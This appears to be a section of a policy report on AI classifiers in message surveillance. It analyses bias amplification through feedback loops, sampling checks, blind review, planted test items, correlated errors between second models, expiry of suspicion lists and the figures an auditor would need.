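Reviewers may also start to share the classifier's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but 50 participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65.3% of the time.

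A new group then did the task with this classifier. On each trial, participants gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with the classifier to 56.3% while they worked with it, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials. Participants gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so they were not copying it. A comparison group that saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

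The classifier exaggerated the bias because the labels were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. With no other pattern to learn, always choosing the more common label matches the most labels. Something similar could happen if reviewers are nearly guessing about an unfamiliar dialect and lean slightly towards confirming the flag.

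In the same study, by contrast, people who worked with an accurate algorithm on a task with moving dots became more accurate themselves. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. A reviewer may therefore pick up a classifier's bias without noticing.

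Glickman and Sharot tested most of the loop, but they did not take the last step of training a second classifier on the new group's answers. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that this step does happen with language models, because people adopt a model's biases and their decisions then enter the text and feedback used to train its successor.

Suggestions from a language model can change the labels available for training. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues described earlier, unaided workers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 excerpts about Covid vaccination, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. A classifier trained on the assisted labels would learn that this motive was nearly five times as common. *WhoSaidIt* avoided this influence by showing annotators the model's answer only after they had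 recorded their own.

### A classifier that trained and graded others

The closest documented case involving text is Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and is closing it at the end of 2026. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it.

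Researchers turned Perspective's scores into training labels, often by counting anything above a threshold such as 0.7 as toxic. They then tested the resulting models against Perspective's scores, so a model that corrected Perspective's mistakes would do worse on the test than one that repeated them.

Perspective flagged African-American English and content about LGBTQIA+ people too often, and it missed a good deal of hate directed at marginalised groups. Developers of language models also used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, so their models were trained on less of the writing that it wrongly flagged. Because Jigsaw did not document who labelled its own data, outsiders cannot establish why Perspective over-flagged African-American English.

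The writing style of a few people can have a similar effect. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites a hate speech data set in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on such data may learn how an author writes instead of what makes a tweet hateful. A collection of confirmed threats could have the same weakness if a few people wrote most of them.

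Hartmann and colleagues make a strong case that the evaluation was circular. But they did not measure how much the bias grew from one model to the next, and toxicity in public comments is different from a threat in a private message.

Language models can also train on text they have generated. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, using a small model and short professional biographies. After training the model on biographies written by people, they had it generate new ones, trained it on those and repeated the process five times. They measured how much the model's recognition of professions differed between men and women.

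This gender gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 when the model completed biographies that began with human-written text. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model had become less accurate, and two other measures of bias were still higher than at the start, so the smaller gap does not mean the model had become fair.

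A usual warning sign also failed, because the model became steadily better at predicting its training text, which can look like progress. This could be a problem for developers who have too few real threats and use a language model to invent more.

### How much is known about message surveillance

Theory and simulation solidly support the complete loop, but its effect on real message surveillance is still an inference. The earlier accounts of Gaggle, the Dutch police model and Israel's Unit 8200 do not establish that developers retrained a classifier on its own confirmed flags, let alone that this put more innocent people on a list. Lavender was reportedly trained on data about known militants, which is evidence that lists of suspects can supply training data, but not that Lavender's own flags did.

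Selective labels are better documented. For example, the developers chose the Dutch model's training sentences using a list of signal words. Because they didn't use an earlier version of the classifier to select them, this case shows only part of the loop.

### Retraining on reviewed alerts

Practitioners can reply that retraining on reviewed alerts usually reduces false alarms, because dismissals also serve as labels. In the 10-million-message example, careful reviewers dismiss about 9,000 false alerts a day. Each is a harmless message that was wrongly flagged, so it is more useful for training than a random harmless message. Dialect B would supply about 300 of these corrections and dialect A only 100, so the group with the most false alarms would also provide the most training data for reducing them.

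Some evidence supports this view. Glickman and Sharot's classifier was 96% accurate when they trained it on correct labels and 66% accurate when they trained it on participants' answers. Perspective's history is also consistent with it. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. But Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing the details, so nobody outside the company can tell whether reviewed alerts caused the change or how many of the 10,000 were harmless.

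Neither example measures false alarms before and after an organisation retrained a threat classifier on its own reviewed alerts. The reply is still convincing when reviewers dismiss most false flags and developers use those dismissals in retraining. It is much weaker if the organisation stores only confirmations, or if hurried reviewers confirm half the alerts they see.

Retraining that reduces false alarms can also make the classifier miss more threats. Suppose it cuts the false flags in dialect B from 600 to 200 but lowers recall from 80% to 70%. Reviewers would have 410 fewer alerts to read, but the classifier would miss ten more threats. The organisation would see only the improvement in its figures, unless reviewers also read a random sample of the messages the classifier did not flag.

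## Checks on reviewers, thresholds and lists

A random sample of unflagged messages can reveal threats that a classifier missed, but when threats are rare the sample has to be enormous. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 unflagged messages from the service that carries 10 million a day, 100 of them real threats. Even if the classifier had missed all 100, only one unflagged message in 100,000 would be a threat, and the chance of finding none in the sample would be

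(1 − 1/100,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 90%

If the classifier had missed only ten, the chance of an empty sample would be 99%. An empty sample is therefore almost as likely with a useless classifier as with a good one.

| Threats among unflagged messages | Chance that 10,000 messages contain none | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one | Eight-hour shifts, at 20 seconds a message |
|---|---|---|---|
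| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 21 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 208 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3 million | 2,083 |

As a rule of thumb, the sample size has to be about three divided by the rate. An organisation could read 3 million messages in 300 days at 10,000 a day, which would occupy about seven people full time.

Weighted sampling takes less reading because readers concentrate on messages that scored just below the threshold. In the example where reviewers could read only 1,000 alerts a day, the threshold was 0.90 and 30 real threats fell below it. Of these, 20 were among the 9,090 messages that scored between 0.70 and 0.90. Reading one in ten of those messages takes five hours and has an 88% chance of finding at least one threat. Reading the same number drawn at random from all messages below the threshold would have a 0.3% chance. Because the readers saw one in ten of the messages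 in the 0.70 to 0.90 range, each threat they find there represents about ten threats in that range.

This can show that a threshold is too high, and it gives developers labels for borderline messages. It does little to find the ten threats with very low scores, such as those in an unknown code. If readers saw one in 10,000 of the low-scoring messages, each threat they found would stand for 10,000. Their estimate would be zero on about 999 days in 1,000 and at least 10,000 on the other, when the actual number is ten. A better way to find these threats is to look up the score of each threat that a victim or a classmate reports. That exposes nobody else's messages, although it finds only threats that somebody reported.

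Random sampling also intrudes on people whom nobody suspects. At 10,000 messages a day, strangers would read 3.65 million private messages a year. OpenAI's *combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that the company's experts review material only when a classifier flags potential abuse. That limit protects users' privacy, but it rules out using random samples to find what the classifier missed.

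Sampling can also put innocent people under suspicion. If readers mistook one harmless message in 1,000 for a threat, they would wrongly confirm ten threats a day. If each day's traffic contained ten missed threats, they would find a real one only about every 100 days. An organisation should therefore use the sample only to measure the classifier, hide the names, and delete the text after counting. It would still need a rule for emergencies, because nobody could expect a reader to ignore a plan to kill someone that night.

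### Judging before seeing the score

To reduce anchoring, an organisation can hide the score and any written rationale until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The reviewer then sees the machine's output and may change the judgement, and the file keeps both versions.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this arrangement with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Some saw an AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional diagnoses, and they took no longer than the others.

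Radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start did marginally better overall than those who judged first, even though they followed some of its errors, because the AI was more accurate than they were. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice, one in which it slightly improved predictions and one in which it made no difference.

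Agreeing with the machine does more damage when most alerts are false, so the drawback is probably worth accepting in a queue where 93% of flagged messages are harmless. Reviewers may also follow bad advice as well as good. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology staff moved their estimates towards the AI's whether or not this made them more accurate.

Keeping both judgements lets a manager see how often the machine changes reviewers' minds, but only where they first disagreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the AI agree from the start. As with the before-and-after test, the organisation would also have to mix in unflagged messages, which adds work.

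### Planted test items

Blind reading won't help a reviewer who has stopped expecting real threats. Airports address this by projecting stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags. If the screener spots the fake weapon, the system identifies it as a test. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these fake weapons must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work.

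Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats used to test them, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). That figure doesn't show whether the tests improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that. In this study, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, the students found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, but took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T. False alarms stayed below 2.2% and did not rise significantly.

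However, when participants had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly on the letter the researchers planted more often. A company that plants only explicit threats may therefore do little to help reviewers notice coded ones.

The false-alarm result may not carry over to messages either, because furious sentences are often ambiguous, unlike the letter T. The low-prevalence effect lowers false alarms as well as detection, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, so making threats seem more common could raise both. If planted threats led reviewers to wrongly confirm 6% rather than 5% of the 930 harmless alerts in a 1,000-alert queue, about nine more innocent people a day would come under suspicion.

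A message queue also needs planted harmless items, such as a violent song lyric, because a reviewer who confirmed every alert would catch every planted threat and look perfect. Planting 20 items among 1,000 alerts adds only 2% to the reading, but each reviewer's score is imprecise. With ten reviewers, each would see about 40 planted items a month. A reviewer who judged 35 of them correctly could have a true success rate from about 74% to 95%, so a manager should not discipline anyone over one month's score.

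Fake items also have to look real. When Riz à Porta and colleagues showed 600 of the airport's test images to 51 screeners, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose objects in a tray and 8% for items projected onto bags. Reviewers might similarly recognise invented threats by their style, and then look for tests instead of real threats. Old cases with the names changed would be more convincing, but the software would have to stop them before anyone could refer them to the police.

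### A second reader

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, but the result depends on what happens when they disagree. The next table uses 1,000 alerts, 70 of them real threats. Each reviewer confirms 90% of the real threats and 5% of the harmless messages.

| Rule | Real threats confirmed | Harmless messages confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 63 | 47 | 58% |
| Either reader can confirm | 69 | 91 | 43% |
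| Both must confirm, with independent errors | 57 | 2 | 96% |
| Both must confirm, and the second repeats half the first's wrong confirmations | 57 | 23 | 71% |

Requiring both readers to confirm a message suits a decision to call the police, while accepting either reader's confirmation suits a decision to look more closely. Requiring both also takes less reading, because the second reader sees only the 110 messages that the first confirmed, whereas accepting either requires the second to read the 890 that the first dismissed.

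Giving the second reader some dismissed messages as well would hide the first reader's decisions, but both readers would still be judging the same ambiguous text.

Direct evidence on double reading is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which it reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not, and they warn that it may be too expensive for real searches.

### A second model

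A second language model costs much less than a second person. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, labelled data better than people in four of five kinds of task and cost about a twentieth as much as hired annotators. It also warns that GPT-3.5's estimates of its own confidence can be unreliable, so an operator can't safely use such estimates to choose which cases need a person.

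A second model's agreement with the first is weak evidence if the two make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and compared their errors. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a comparison of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

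Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Using a different type of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of machine judge made correlated errors, and that passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

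Adding models helps less than one would expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on judging how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine models agreed on one data set, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

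None of these experiments used real threats, but the correlations can illustrate what a second model might do. If two models wrongly flag harmless messages at the same low rate, the correlation between their errors nearly equals the share of the first model's false flags that the second repeats. The table applies this to the day with 90 correctly flagged threats and 10,000 false flags. It assumes the second model also flags 90% of the 90 threats, which leaves 81.

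| Correlation between errors | False flags that remain | Precision after both models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.07 | about 710 | 10% |
| 0.56 | about 5,600 | 1.4% |

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and smaller ones whose weights are public. Even with a correlation that low, nine in ten of the remaining flags would be wrong. Before anyone could treat the second model's agreement as confirmation, at least half of the remaining flags would have to be right, which means the model could repeat at most 81 of the 10,000 false flags, or 0.8%.

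It could be useful as a filter long before that. With a correlation of 0.07, it would cut the reviewers' queue from 10,090 messages to about 790, but it would also miss nine real threats. Reviewers could use the time saved to read whole conversations.

A weaker second model can be a poor choice even if it makes different mistakes from the first. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored 93.3% on their own.

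The researchers recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. A company could take 200 flags that investigators have shown to be false and count how many of those messages the second model also flags. It should do this separately for each dialect, because an overall figure can hide mistakes that both models make on one dialect. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of models, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse.

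Giving a second model different information may help more than choosing a different brand of model. If the first model saw only a mistranslated snippet, a second model that reads the original conversation could correct the error, but one that reads the same snippet will probably repeat it.

### Expiry, copies and recorded doubts

Suspicion lists need a check that removes outdated entries even when everyone has forgotten them. Under automatic expiry, software deletes an entry on a fixed date unless an official signs a renewal and cites new evidence. Another flag on the same message, or the same report forwarded by a different agency, would not count as new evidence.

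In the earlier example, a list gained 900 wrong entries a year, and each stayed for 20 years. If entries expired after three years, the number of wrong ones would settle at 2,700 instead of 18,000. But the rule would also delete real suspects who had gone into hiding. If five suspects a year hid for ten years without leaving any new evidence, the list would be missing 35 people who belonged on it, while having 15,300 fewer wrong entries. Expiry would be a mistake only if losing one such suspect did more harm than keeping about 437 innocent people listed.

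The evidence for making entries expire is indirect. A third of the Americans who complained about the US watchlist and were on it came off, which suggests that a required review can remove many entries. The US five-year rule for shared criminal intelligence requires such a review, but it lets an official renew an entry on the old evidence. Requiring new evidence would make routine renewal harder, but it would also add work on genuine long-running cases.

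Deleting an entry from the original list does not delete the copies in other systems. If five systems hold a copy and each independently applies a correction 90% of the time, all five will be corrected only 59% of the time. The organisation that made the entry therefore needs a log of everyone who received it, and each recipient should confirm that it has made the correction. Alternatively, other agencies could query one central list instead of copying it, so that a deletion would take effect everywhere at once. Both designs create a new sensitive record, either of who received a name or of who searched for it. An officer who saw the entry may also have written a note that a man is "known for threats". Neither design would find that note, because it is not a copy of the entry.

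An entry should also tell its next reader how weak or strong the evidence was. For example:

> Model version 4.1 flagged this message on 3 March with a score of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90. About 7% of messages flagged at this threshold are real threats. One of two reviewers thought the message was a song lyric. Nobody has spoken to the writer. This entry expires in three years.

A few lines like these take up almost no storage space. The file should show the message before the score, so that the score doesn't influence how later readers interpret the message. Officials may leave out doubts that a defence lawyer could use, so the software should automatically record disagreement between reviewers.

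### Labels from outcomes

To stop a classifier from learning its reviewers' mistakes, an organisation can record each reviewer's decision separately from what independent evidence later showed about the case. That evidence might be a weapon, a witness or proof that someone else was using the account. Developers would train the next classifier only on cases with such evidence. Schroeder and colleagues measured inflated scores for GPT-4, which is one reason to keep the two records separate.

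The rule discards most of the available data, but the loss is smaller than it seems, because a strict rule is essential for the label "threat" and much less important for the label "harmless". In the 10-million-message example, careful reviewers confirmed 85 real threats and 1,000 harmless messages. If developers labelled all of these as threats, 92% of the labels would be wrong. The same reviewers dismissed 9,000 harmless messages and only five real threats, so about one dismissal in 1,800 was wrong. Those five threats are probably the best disguised, however, and if developers relax the rule for dismissals, the next classifier will learn to classify similar messages as harmless.

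Outcome data are also selective, because police investigate only the alerts that reviewers confirm. A company can learn more by having someone who has not seen the scores read a random sample of dismissed alerts in full. The reader's conclusions are still judgements about words, so the company should store them separately from outcomes that investigators established.

### What an outside auditor would need

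An auditor needs the results of each of these checks in enough detail to calculate error rates. Several organisations have published such figures, though mostly on subjects other than threatening messages.

| Figure | What it can reveal | Closest published example |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised and the share that reviewers confirm | How much reviewers filter out | German government figures on air passengers |
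| Planted threats caught and planted harmless items confirmed | Whether reviewers read closely and can refuse | The 88% detection rate at one European airport, for fake threats only |
| Size and results of samples below the threshold | What the classifier misses | None among the organisations described here |
| Recall for different groups | Whom the threshold leaves unprotected | OpenAI's results for its abuse-image classifier |
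| Outcomes of referrals, including unresolved cases | Whether referrals were right | Irish police figures for 2020, which ICCL obtained |
| Age of entries, renewals and removals | Whether wrong entries pile up | GAO's figures on Americans who complained about the watchlist |

Companies more often publish only a count. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the company made 516 reports to the US clearing house for child-abuse material in 2025. Anthropic reported 859 images to the same body between 15 April 2024 and 31 March 2025. These counts don't measure how often a company's reports are right. Runway says its staff review everything the software flags, so it should be able to count the flags they dismissed. Publishing that number would let outsiders calculate what share of its flags reviewers confirm.

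A company can reasonably object that publishing its thresholds and test messages would help people evade detection. It could instead show them to an auditor in confidence and publish only the resulting error rates.

Intelligence services need an auditor with access to secret files. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has that access, and it has helped expose improper FBI searches of data collected under Section 702, a foreign surveillance law. But the board is down to one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A critic told Nextgov that the board now lacks both the multiple members and the independence it was supposed to have.
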